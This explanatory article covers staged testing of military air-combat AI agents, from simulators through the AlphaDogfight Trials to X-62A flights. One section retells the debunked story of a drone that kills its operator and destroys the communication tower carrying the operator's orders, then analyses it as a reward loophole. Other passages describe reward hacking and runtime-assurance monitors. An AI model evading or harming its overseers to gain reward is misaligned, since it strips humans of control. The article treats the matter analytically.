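# Training military autonomous agents in simulation before live trials

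## How autonomous agents are trained and tested in stages

Armed forces have begun to put software in control of combat aircraft. Such a program, called an agent, monitors conditions such as its own height and speed and the positions of other aircraft, and chooses what to do next. A machine-learned agent develops its tactics by practising in a simulator, rather than having programmers write them out line by line. Over millions of mock engagements, training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The agent then passes through a series of test stages, called tiers: more detailed simulators, ground rigs, a test aircraft with a human on board who can take over, the uncrewed aircraft itself, and finally trials by the units that would use it.

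Militaries tested weapons in stages before those weapons used machine learning. *BMD Test Philosophy*, a 1998 chart from the Pentagon's missile-defence organisation (BMDO), plots the number of trials at each stage, from computer models through ground tests of real hardware to flight tests. Engineers at that time used simulators to study interceptors they had designed by hand. An agent trained by trial and error gets its behaviour from the simulator, so it can learn the simulator's mistakes as if they were facts about the world.

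### Learning by trial and error

The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent works out what to do from the rewards that follow its actions. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, set out the standard form. At each time step the agent observes a state s and takes an action a. The world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a reward R(s, a), which is a single number. The rule that turns what the agent observes into an action is its policy. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

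E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. One simulated engagement from start to finish is an episode. A real aircraft never has the whole state, only what its sensors and data links supply, so in practice the policy works from an observation, which is partial and sometimes wrong.

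*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) is an open simulator for air combat beyond visual range, where pilots cannot see each other and depend on sensors and missiles. It gives the policy a table with 40 numbers for each aircraft and missile, including position, speed, orientation, team and weapon state. Every 0.4 seconds of simulated time, the policy picks one of 15 changes of heading (up to 45 degrees either way), one of 15 changes of height, one of 9 changes of speed, and whether to fire, for a total of 4,050 possible actions. An ordinary flight controller moves the control surfaces, so the policy doesn't have to learn to keep the aircraft level. The reward is a weighted sum of terms for tracking the opponent, keeping a safe height, evading missiles, surviving and winning, with penalties for actions such as duplicate missile launches. The episode ends when the simulator marks the engagement as decided,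 when the learning side has lost all its aircraft, or when time runs out.

Most of those terms are there because the final outcome alone gives the agent too little to learn from. A five-minute engagement at that pace contains 750 decisions but produces only one result, and the agent has to learn which decisions mattered. Adding smaller rewards along the way, which researchers call reward shaping, makes this easier. It also introduces human guesswork, because the agent maximises the sum its designers wrote down, and bad weighting could reward it for trailing an opponent forever without finishing the fight.

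Even with a well-shaped reward, an agent needs many training episodes. It starts by acting almost at random and has to try bad actions to discover that they are bad. Proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm, keeps each update close to the current policy because a large jump can undo what the agent has already learned. The opponents also have to vary, and they may themselves be learning, as in self-play, where an agent fights copies of itself.

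Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, said that training requires millions of runs, in a video quoted in TWZ's *XQ-58 Valkyrie Solves Air Combat ‘Challenge Problem’ While Under AI Control*. No air force could fly that many with real aircraft. The Department of Defense's *FY 2024 Reimbursable Rates* list the F-16C at $14,958 an hour for users elsewhere in the department. At that rate, a million five-minute engagements would cost about $1.25 billion, excluding crashed aircraft, and would keep one aircraft in the air for nine and a half years.

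Sun and Tan measured their program running one-against-one combat at 104 times real time, in a single process on a desktop processor. At that speed, the same million engagements would take one copy about 33 days, or 34 copies about a day. This estimate excludes the computing needed for learning, and the speed falls to 17 times real time with eight aircraft a side. A few hundred copies could plausibly train an agent many millions of times in 24 hours, as Major Ross Elder, another test pilot in that video, described.

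### The tiers, from fast simulation to operational test

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the tradeoff that determines the order of the stages. Methods that can examine many circumstances do so by simplifying, while the most accurate tests are too slow and expensive to examine more than a few.

| Tier | What is real | What is usually simulated |
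|---|---|---|
| Fast, low-fidelity simulation | The policy | Aircraft, sensors, weapons, opponents |
| High-fidelity simulation | The agent's full software, sometimes human operators | The same things in more detail |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | The flight computer as well | The flight, the sensor inputs, the opponents |
| Surrogate aircraft with a safety pilot | An aircraft in real air, and its crew | Opponents, weapons, often sensor contacts |
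| Final vehicle | The intended aircraft and its links to a human commander | Weapons, often opponents |
| Operational test | Production-like aircraft, their intended users, other forces | Weapon effects, and threats that a range cannot reproduce |

A five-minute fight in fast simulation takes about three seconds on one desktop processor at the speed Sun and Tan report. This tier exposes policies that lose, fly into the ground, exploit a loophole in the reward or fail from an unusual starting position. It cannot expose faults involving anything the simulation's programmers left out. The Department of Defense speaks of testing over trillions of scenarios this way, which looks optimistic for air combat because a trillion one-minute engagements would take 10,000 copies of Sun and Tan's program nearly two years.

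High-fidelity simulation adds better models of aerodynamics, radar and missiles, and can run the same code that will run in flight. It catches software errors and tactics that work only against a crude missile model. It is also slower. Some agents' decision software runs properly only in real time, so a five-minute engagement takes five minutes to simulate. Good simulators of whole battles are also scarce. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), reports that the department lacks both the simulated and the open-air infrastructure to assess weapons in realistic combat. High-fidelity simulation is not sharply separated from the tier below, and the Air Force used the words "high fidelity" for the simulations in which agents for its XQ-58A drone spent millions of hours.

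In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the agent runs on the real flight computer while other machines simulate everything else. The test mainly checks whether decisions arrive on time, since a policy that runs quickly on a workstation may lag on an aircraft's processor. It also exposes mismatched data formats and memory shortages. Each trial runs in real time and occupies a specialised rig. According to DOT&E, cost and complexity effectively rule out building such rigs for exercises with large forces, so engineers learn much more from this tier about a single aircraft than about a formation.

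A surrogate is a test aircraft that stands in for the one the agent is meant to fly. The best known is the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft and carries a safety pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that AI agents flew it 12 times in December 2022, during which engineers could switch from one team's algorithms to another's in minutes. An hour in the air costs thousands of times more than an hour of simulation, based on the F-16's hourly rate, which is only a rough guide for a one-off aircraft. Flight exposes the agent to real air, control delays and measurement noise, the usual sources of the simulation-to-reality gap. The Department of Defense suggests progressing in steps even within this tier, from small, cheap drones to the X-62A. Surrogate flights do not reveal faults specific to the final vehicle, because the surrogate is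 a different machine. In a small illustration of this difference, Sun and Tan trained a policy only on the F-16, and it won an average of 45.5 per cent of its engagements in four other aircraft types, even with the flight controller adapted to each and every test run in the same simulator.

Tests on the final vehicle expose the agent to the data links, engine and commander it will have in service. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* describes such a flight from October 2026. The pilot of an F-22 fighter sent broad orders to a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet built by Anduril, and software on board turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The article does not specify whether that software is a learned policy, a hand-written program or both. These trials can reveal lost messages, misread orders and integration faults. They can also lead to the loss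 of the aircraft, since nobody on board can take over.

Operational testing checks whether the intended users can do their job with the system under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for such tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. A large exercise is a step toward an operational test, though not one itself. For example, Trevithick (2026) reported in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* that the Air Force's combat drones would join crewed aircraft in an exercise called Emerald Flag. This is the only scale at which crews really misunderstand their machines, or several systems interact in ways that no one planned. Trials are also fewest at this scale, because range space, radio spectrum, security rules and cost limit live testing. The Department of Defense expects testing to continue after a system enters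 service, reasoning that many of the most serious failures are very rare.

### Live, virtual and constructive testing

In reports of these trials, "live" often describes only part of the trial. Pentagon testers sort participants into three kinds. A live participant is a real system in the real world, a virtual one is a simulated system operated by a real person, and a constructive one is a simulated system with a simulated operator. A single flight can combine all three, and testers then call it a live, virtual, constructive (LVC) test.

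In mixed tests, a computer simulates an opponent in the same airspace as the real aircraft and sends the opponent's position to the agent as if a sensor had detected it. As the agent manoeuvres the real aircraft, the aircraft's new position goes back to the computer, which moves the opponent and calculates whether any simulated missile would have hit. Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes a December 2025 example in which two real BQM-177A target drones took orders from a virtual F/A-18 fighter and defended patrol stations over a Californian sea range against two simulated adversaries. The X-62A flights of December 2022 also put a real aircraft against simulated opponents.

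Developers use simulated opponents before live trials because a simulated opponent cannot collide with anyone, needs no fuel, and can repeat the same attack exactly. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* adds that engineers want to isolate one problem at a time, so that a faulty sensor does not confuse the results when they are studying how the agent steers.

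The drawback is that a test cannot check the parts it simulates. A software opponent behaves as its programmers think an enemy would, and the agent receives far cleaner data on its position than radar or infrared sensors would provide. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, lists real-world sensors and non-cooperative adversaries among the things the X-62A's work had lacked until then. The X-62A has since used live infrared data to intercept a real T-38 jet, which fills part of that gap.

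### Three claims behind a staged programme

In a webinar on AI testing, CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, said, "Comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components or AI enabled systems." Developers therefore combine partial evidence from every tier into an argument that rests on three claims, each of which can fail while the other two hold.

One claim is that the early tiers screen out bad agents cheaply. The Department of Defense recommends running large batches of simulated trials to find where an agent plainly fails and where it easily succeeds, so that expensive tests can concentrate on the uncertain cases in between. This assumes that failure in simulation predicts failure in reality, and that the important faults can appear in the simulator. The assumption is less reliable when engineers select agents by simulated score. If they pick the best of ten thousand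 policies, the winner may score highest partly because it exploits the simulator's errors.

Engineers are then supposed to use the later tiers to check and correct the simulator. An official of one of the two programmes that flew the X-62A in 2022 told the Air Force Research Laboratory that flying the agents was critical for measuring the difference between simulator and flight. The Department of Defense recommends running identical tests in both settings and comparing the spread of the results as well as the average. A mismatch usually means that a model or assumption in the simulator is wrong, so engineers correct it and rerun the earlier trials.

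This approach assumes that the few conditions flown represent the untested ones, and that the flights included whatever was in doubt. For example, a flight against a simulated opponent can correct the model of the aircraft but not the model of the opponent. Correcting the simulator also normally leads to retraining, which produces a new agent. The X-62A team could fly an updated agent within hours, which is a real advantage for research, but flights of the old agent are then only indirect evidence about the new one.

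The remaining claim is that onboard limits contain the harm while there is still little evidence about the agent. In runtime assurance, a separate, simpler system monitors the agent and overrides it when it nears a boundary. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that one such system completed all 14 of its test points on the X-62A, with a human pilot rather than an agent pushing at the limits. The Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence about the agent when a validated runtime assurance system is on board. This approach works only if engineers can express the harm as a limit on something the aircraft measures, the measurement is right, and the recovery manoeuvre is safe. A minimum height easily meets the first condition, but a rule against attacking the wrong aircraft does not, because no instrument measures whether a radar contact is a lawful target.

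### Safe flight, victory and the use of force

It matters whether a trial was designed to test if an agent flies safely, if it wins, or if it uses force only where it should, because evidence on one carries over poorly to the others. Testers can judge whether a flight was safe from recordings of the agent's height, its position relative to airspace boundaries and its distance from other aircraft. Win rates depend on the opponents, so a high rate against weak or predictable ones proves little. A test of the use of force has to include occasions when the right action is to hold fire.

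Most published trials address safe flight and winning. The announcement of the 2022 flights describes agents that kept within real airspace boundaries while manoeuvring against simulated adversaries, though it gives no win rate. The Navy's drones defended their stations against aircraft already labelled as hostile. In Sun and Tan's simulator, the policy's observations include each aircraft's team, and when the policy fires, the simulator picks an eligible target. None of the reward terms they list penalises shooting at a bystander.

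There are innocent explanations. Much of the work is secret, and militaries have little reason to publish how their aircraft tell friend from foe. TWZ reported in 2023 that the Air Force had repeatedly said a human operator would stay somewhere in the loop when it used highly autonomous drones, at least for the foreseeable future. If a person decides whether to fire, the agent's judgement needs less testing, but the programme has more need to check that the person has enough time and information to decide. The Department of Defense says LVC tests can examine compliance with rules of engagement. Such a test would need to include airliners, friendly aircraft with broken transponders and contacts that nobody can identify, and to count the shots the agent should not have taken.

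## The AlphaDogfight Trials: winning in simulation alone

In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, began the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether software could learn to dogfight. The contest involved close-range, one-on-one fights between aircraft using only guns. It took place entirely in simulation, ahead of a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution, that later put agents in a crewed F-16. Tim Grayson, who ran the DARPA office responsible, explained the choice of task in Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. He called dogfighting "a closed-world problem" that an algorithm can learn well, and thought machines were still a long way from the wider judgement a battle requires.

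Eight teams entered: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), they ranged from major defence contractors to a firm of four people, and each had less than a year to build an agent. At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents could barely fly. By the second, in January, DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, thought their flying looked a lot like the basic manoeuvres that fighter pilots learn.

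### The arena and its rules

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator, called the Coliseum. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Coliseum combined APL's own software with an open-source flight model called JSBSim. JSBSim calculates how an aircraft's speed, position and attitude change in response to its controls. The Coliseum used JSBSim to fly two simulated F-16s against each other faster than real time.

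Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), from Lockheed Martin's team, describe the rules in detail in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. The simulator accepted commands for the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times a second, so an agent had to learn to fly as well as fight, without the flight controller that Sun and Tan's policy relies on.

Neither aircraft fired bullets. An agent did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone extending from the agent's nose, two degrees wide and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, damage built up each second at the rate

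(3000 − d) / 2500,

which is 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000. An aircraft lost when damage had used up its health, or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, a floor that pilots call the hard deck. If both aircraft survived for 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

### How APL trained its own opponents

APL gave the teams several practice opponents. The simplest, Zombie, flew straight and level like a cruise missile. A scripted agent called BUD FSM recognised the state of the fight and picked a prepared response. Such an agent might, for example, slow down sharply to make a pursuer overshoot. The most capable, AlphaMav0, learned through self-play.

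An agent that practises only against its latest self can forget how to beat older tactics. The Coliseum therefore kept the older versions and trained new ones against them, as DeMay and colleagues describe:

1. The newest agent fights stored copies of earlier versions, whose policies no longer change.
2. The Coliseum estimates each version's skill with an Elo rating, a method that Arpad Elo devised for chess. Only the gap between two ratings matters: on the chess scale, a lead of 200 points predicts that a player will take about 76 per cent of the points. The method treats each result as a noisy sample of skill, so an accurate rating takes many games.
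3. The Coliseum picks the next opponent at random, with better odds for the more skilled versions. Weak ones still turn up occasionally, which keeps the opposition varied.
4. At intervals it checks how often the new agent is winning. Once the agent reaches a set win ratio, the Coliseum stores a copy as another opponent, and training continues under the next version number.
5. Reaching that ratio also moves the agent to a harder task, one step closer to the full fight.

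The last step is curriculum learning, in which an agent starts on an easy task and then applies what it has learned to a harder one. A curriculum for dogfighting might begin with a target flying straight ahead and end with an opponent that turns to attack.

Elo ratings rank agents only against others in the same pool, so if every version shares a blind spot, the ratings can keep rising while the blind spot remains. The two leading teams guarded against this by varying the opponents. Lockheed Martin used thirty opponents in addition to self-play, some built to imitate rival teams, and capped any one opponent's chance of selection at 11.7 per cent. Heron's lead developer told Aviation Week that his company used a league of 102 agents with different rewards, neural network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft.

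### Shaped rewards and their side effects

The contest's score was a poor training signal for a beginner, because an agent that can hardly fly may never get its nose within a degree of another aircraft and so never earn a reward to learn from. Reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards along the way, avoids this problem, but DeMay and colleagues warn that it is prone to encouraging behaviour that the designers did not intend or that goes against the spirit of the game. It can also keep an agent from finding the best policy, because the designers have already decided part of the answer. DeMay and colleagues suggest that a good curriculum can make shaping unnecessary.

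Lockheed Martin's team trained three policies, each with a different reward. The first earned most by staying behind the opponent's tail, where the opponent could do little about it. The second earned more for hits at close range, and the third earned the same for a hit at any distance. A fourth policy, the selector, chose ten times a second which of the three would fly.

Reward shaping seems to have helped. Pope and colleagues tested 13 versions of their agent in 300 fights each. When the selector's reward counted only gun hits given and taken, the agent won 91 more fights than it lost. Six versions with added reward terms for pointing at the opponent and staying above the hard deck each won 98 to 134 more fights than they lost, although their training also differed in other ways.

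But the team also ran into the kind of side effect that APL describes. While training the two shooting policies, the engineers gave both aircraft ten times the normal health, so that exchanges of fire lasted longer and the agent gathered more experience of them. The agent's inputs did not include how much health its opponent had left. The version that fought Heron in the final had ranked first of the 13 in the team's own tests. It tended to break off inside 800 feet to get into a better position for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept closing in. Heron's aircraft ended most of these fights with almost no health left. Pope and colleagues suspect that the extra health in training caused this, and write that they "inadvertently trained our agent to allow giving away near victories".

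Computer hardware caused a different problem. The same policy, given the same inputs on a different type of graphics processor, produced outputs that differed by about a millionth. At 50 updates a second, these differences grew until the simulated fights diverged, sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. The team suspected rounding and retrained its policies with inputs cut to six decimal places and commands cut to two. The fights diverged even though both computers ran the same simulation, which is a good reason to test an agent on the real flight computer before it flies.

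### The results of August 2020

The final event took place online because of the pandemic, and APL broadcast it from 18 to 20 August 2020. The teams spent a day fighting APL's agents and a day fighting each other, and the best four advanced to a knockout with 20 fights in each match. Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2, and Heron beat Aurora by 17 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4 in the final.

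Over the three days, Heron's agent, Falco, scored 213 kills against other agents and lost 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. One of the four finalists still crashed three times on the last day. The contest counted a crash as just another lost fight, which is a lenient rule for an agent that might later fly a real aircraft.

Falco then met an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and was a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course. Falco won 5 to 0, and Banger never got a shot in. Most of the fights ended quickly as the two aircraft flew at each other. In the fifth, Banger held out longer by taking the fight down towards the hard deck. This was a sensible tactic because Heron's agents had earlier hit the deck in almost half of their defensive fights, but Heron had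 since trained them to avoid it. Only Banger could adapt between fights, because the organisers did not let agents learn during the event.

Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's agent, which had lost heavily to Falco, did just as well as Falco against a human, beating an instructor-course graduate 5 to 0. Five fights prove little statistically, but the result suggests that something in the set-up helped both agents and that Heron's training was only part of the explanation.

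### How much practice Falco had

Press accounts of Falco's training contradict each other. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports more than 4 billion simulations. *AI Versus Ace* gives 4 billion dogfights, equal to about 12 years of combat experience. Aviation Week gives at least 4 billion "training examples" and the equivalent of 30 years. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron's vice president said 31 years of flight training, and the interviewer recalled Heron speaking of 4 billion steps over five weeks.

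"Steps" is almost certainly right. A step is one decision, and Heron's lead developer said Falco made about ten a second. At that rate, four billion steps take 400 million seconds, or 12.7 years, which matches the lower figure. Four billion complete dogfights would fit into 12 years only if each lasted less than a tenth of a second. Fights lasted five minutes at most, so 12.7 years holds at least 1.3 million of them, and Falco probably fought millions of engagements rather than billions.

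The higher figure is harder to explain, because thirty-one years at ten decisions a second would take nearly 10 billion steps. Heron said "at least" 4 billion, so the total may have been higher, or the two figures may cover different parts of the training. It is unclear from the published accounts which explanation is right. By even the lower estimate, Falco had about 55 times Banger's 2,000 hours.

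### What the simulator allowed

The simulator gave each agent the other aircraft's exact position, velocity, attitude and remaining health, with no sensor noise. This precision mattered a great deal to the way Falco fought, because two fighters flying at each other at 400 knots each close from 3,000 feet to 500 in less than two seconds, and an error of one degree in the measured direction can turn a hit into a miss. Heron credited its wins over Lockheed Martin to the fractions of a second in which Falco's aim was on target and its opponent's was slightly off. Radar or a camera would provide a less exact position, after a delay.

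The simulated gun also made the task easier. Because damage depended only on where the nose pointed, no agent had to learn when to fire, allow for bullet travel time, or save ammunition. Heron's developer admitted that data on when to fire is very sparse.

Pilots don't normally attack head-on as Falco did. Air Force training rules forbid them to pass within 500 feet of each other or to take shots at angles beyond 135 degrees, and Javorsek said both aircraft were routinely breaking these limits. The Center for Public Integrity reports passes that came within 100 feet of a collision. It adds that keeping a distance also matters in war, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly through the debris and lose an engine. Pope and colleagues list only gun damage and the hard deck as causes of defeat, so under those rules debris could not hurt Falco.

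Banger's training had taught him to avoid such passes, and he thought the agent exploited the habit. In a real war the training limits would not apply, and he said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot at a lone enemy. A force that can accept losing an uncrewed aircraft might well agree, but it would still have to show that the aircraft can aim that precisely with real sensors.

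The human pilot also flew under artificial conditions. Banger sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset. An icon pointed to his opponent whenever it left his view, and the display flashed red when he was taking damage. He did not feel the g-forces of a hard turn, which spared him effort but also removed sensations pilots are used to. DIGIT notes that Falco had to stay within the acceleration a human can withstand, so it did not win by making turns a pilot couldn't tolerate. GTRI (2020), which finished sixth, pointed out that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality and that the result might have been different in a familiar setting.

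The trials are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce precise, aggressive flying in a detailed F-16 model within a year, but weak evidence that the same agent would beat a pilot in the air. Justin Mock, who commentated for DARPA, was similarly cautious in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*, saying that the AI worked "in this specific scenario" and that the result was not definitive. Lockheed Martin's team planned to add imperfect information and domain randomisation (varying the simulator's conditions during training) before trying its methods on real aircraft.

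### The drone that did not kill its operator

A more alarming story about simulated training spread in 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, said of a drone at a London conference that "we were training it in simulation" to find and destroy air-defence missiles, with a human operator approving each strike. In his account, which DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn* quotes at length, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, so it killed the operator, who sometimes told it not to strike. When the trainers took points away for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

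None of this happened, in a simulator or anywhere else. Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) quotes an Air Force spokesperson as saying on 2 June 2023, "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation." The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, published a correction the same day. In it, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the thought experiment came from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, though he maintained that the outcome was plausible. The Air Force had an obvious interest in denying the story, but Hamilton, whose talk the story rested on, withdrew it himself.

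The story illustrates a badly specified reward well. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys, and the operator forbids a third of the strikes. An agent that obeys averages 6.7 points a site, and one that gets rid of the operator averages 10. If killing the operator carries a 100-point penalty, doing so lowers the agent's score in any mission with fewer than 30 sites. But the agent can still earn the full 10 points a site without penalty by cutting the radio link, because the designers penalised only one way of silencing the operator, and the agent still gains points by ignoring the operator's orders.

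A better reward function would credit only strikes that the operator had approved and penalize any others, so the agent would gain nothing from silence. This still leaves a loophole if the agent also writes the reports the operator relies on, because it could win more approvals by making doubtful targets look certain. Designers can avoid depending on the reward alone by keeping the final permission outside the learned policy, so that the weapon cannot fire without a valid order.

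The experts DefenseScoop interviewed were sceptical of the story. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, did not think it could have happened as Hamilton described. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about military AI, said that learning agents often surprise people by following instructions too literally or finding a loophole in the reward, but rarely by understanding their situation and turning on their controller. He gave the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris just before it lost.

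Scharre's point also implies that the story could come true only if the programmers had included an operator the drone could attack, a tower it could destroy, and a rule that left it free to fire once the orders stopped. Trial and error can only find actions that the simulator contains. The AlphaDogfight simulator had no operator, radio link or order to hold fire, so agents could not learn to evade such an order there, and testers could not find out whether agents would obey one.

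## Air Combat Evolution: from the simulator to a crewed F-16

DARPA began Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the larger programme behind the AlphaDogfight Trials, in 2019. According to DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), the agency expected dogfights to be rare in future wars but chose them because new fighter pilots also learn on them, and because they have a clear objective and a measurable result. The broader aim was to make pilots confident enough in the software to leave close fighting to it while they directed other aircraft. Javorsek said DARPA would make the engagements harder only after pilots trusted the agents to behave predictably within set bounds.

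The plan was to move the agents from simulation to small drones and then to full-size aircraft. DARPA (2020) chose five developers (Boeing, EpiSci, GTRI, Heron Systems and PhysicsAI) and asked them to progress from the trials' one-on-one fights to two against one and two against two. For the full-size stage, Calspan (2020), a flight-research company, announced a $14.1 million contract to modify up to four L-39 jet trainers.

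### Why DARPA skipped the small drones

In February 2021 the agents flew simulated F-16s in pairs against a single opponent, with a missile as well as a gun. The second friendly aircraft gave them a reason to hold fire, which the AlphaDogfight Trials had lacked. In The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights*, Javorsek said the exercise let his team assess how agents handled firing restrictions meant to protect their own side, but he gave no results.

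The agents were due to fly propeller and jet drones late that year. Javorsek called the move to real flight a critical test, because some earlier agents had relied too much on "digital artifacts from the simulation environment". One such artifact might be the opponent's exact position, which agents received in the AlphaDogfight Trials.

DARPA never flew the drone stage. By 2022 the Air Force Test Pilot School had an upgraded X-62A that agents could control. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who had taken over the programme, said in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that it let ACE go straight to a full-size jet, "saving a year or more". The schedule supports his estimate, since the L-39s were due to dogfight in late 2023 and 2024, and ACE's agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. Much of the saving probably came from staying with the F-16.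 The agents had trained on a simulated F-16 and the X-62A is an F-16, while the drones and the L-39 would each have needed a new flight model and more training.

Drone flights might also have revealed little about fighters. Gregory Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, argues that small drones differ so much from high-performance aircraft in speed and manoeuvrability that results from simulating the drones probably don't apply to the aircraft.

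DARPA still gave up some evidence. With nobody on board a cheap drone, testers can let an agent's mistake continue and see whether the agent recovers, whereas a safety pilot in a jet has to step in early. Several drones can also fly together, which would have let the developers try their two-against-one tactics in the air. There was only one X-62A, and in April 2024 Hefron still described a human and an AI pilot dogfighting as a team as a future milestone, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Success on a very different airframe would also have been evidence that the training method works generally, not only with a good model of the F-16. Johns Hopkins APL reported in 2021 that it was putting the algorithms on its own small aircraft to prepare for the full-size flights. It gave no results, but its records may contain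 some of this evidence.

### How an agent controls the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that has been flying since the 1990s. In any F-16, a computer interprets the pilot's stick movements and calculates how to move the control surfaces, because the designers made the airframe unstable to improve its manoeuvrability. Engineers can make the X-62A imitate another aircraft, such as an MQ-20 drone, by loading a model of that aircraft, and the computers then move the control surfaces to match. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, it imitated an ordinary F-16 for the ACE flights, which kept its handling close to what the agents had trained with.

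ACE's agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, as a pilot does. Two pieces of software connected them to the aircraft. Johns Hopkins APL built a framework called ADOM, which runs agents from different developers, simulates their weapons and applies the training rules. A Lockheed Martin module, the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), sends out the aircraft's speed, position and attitude and converts the returned commands into actuator movements. If the aircraft reaches a set limit, an automatic cut-off called a safety trip takes control from the agent. The safety pilot can also disconnect the agent at any time.

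Lockheed Martin's lead flight-control engineer for the X-62A, Que Harris, said agents send it commands "as if they were sending commands into the simulated model", according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. Developers therefore don't have to rewrite an agent for flight, which removes one source of error. But Search explains that even against a real F-16, the agent received the opponent's data directly, as in the simulator, instead of finding it with sensors. No enemy would supply that data. It may amount to fewer than 100 numbers, whereas a fighter's sensors can produce megabits every second, including false warnings and gaps.

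### Getting an agent ready to fly

Search reports that the software and hardware-in-the-loop tests before the flights took months of planning across dozens of organisations, and that training an agent for ACE could take years. A team from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a newer kind of neural network flying within six months. Search also notes that teams often gave up exploring other algorithms to meet the schedule.

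Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021, describes its own preparation in *Autonomy for the World*. Its agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of opponents. To qualify for flight, an agent had to kill its opponent in more than 90 per cent of the fights it began on the attack, and die in fewer than 10 per cent of those it began on the defensive. The company also measured how smoothly the agent handled the controls and how accurately it aimed.

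Hefron said that agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, but that the simulations lacked rules on how "not to break the airplane", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. An agent could therefore have won with a turn that would have damaged a real F-16, so those early victories are weaker evidence than they appear. The developers added the structural limits before the flights.

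### The first flights, December 2022

Two programmes shared the 12 flights of December 2022. Agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory's own project fought beyond visual range, while ACE's agents fought at close range against simulated opponents controlled by other AI agents. ACE flew agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL, which was now a developer too. On each flight the crew ran several test points, or planned manoeuvres, from different starting positions and against different simulated opponents, with simulated weapons.

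Hefron reported no major issues, but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said were to be expected. The opponents and weapons were simulated in the air just as they had been on the ground, so the differences probably came from real airflow, control delays and measurement noise. Small differences can grow during a fight because the opponent responds to where the aircraft actually goes. DARPA did not describe the differences, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agents flew slightly wider turns than predicted or lost fights they should have won.

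### Against a crewed F-16

ACE flew the X-62A 21 times in three test periods between December 2022 and September 2023. The X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot in the last period, over a couple of weeks in September.

The team started with defensive set-ups, in which the agent had to escape a pursuer. This order makes sense because an experienced pilot in the pursuing aircraft controls most of the collision risk. The agent then attacked, and finally the two aircraft flew at each other nose to nose. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that they came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. That is almost certainly their combined speed, since it is near an F-16's maximum. At that speed they would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds.

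These fights were much more cautious than those in the AlphaDogfight Trials. Shield AI says the live rules required crews to stop a fight if the aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other or dropped below 10,000 feet. The closest pass the Air Force has reported was at 2,000 feet, twice the minimum distance.

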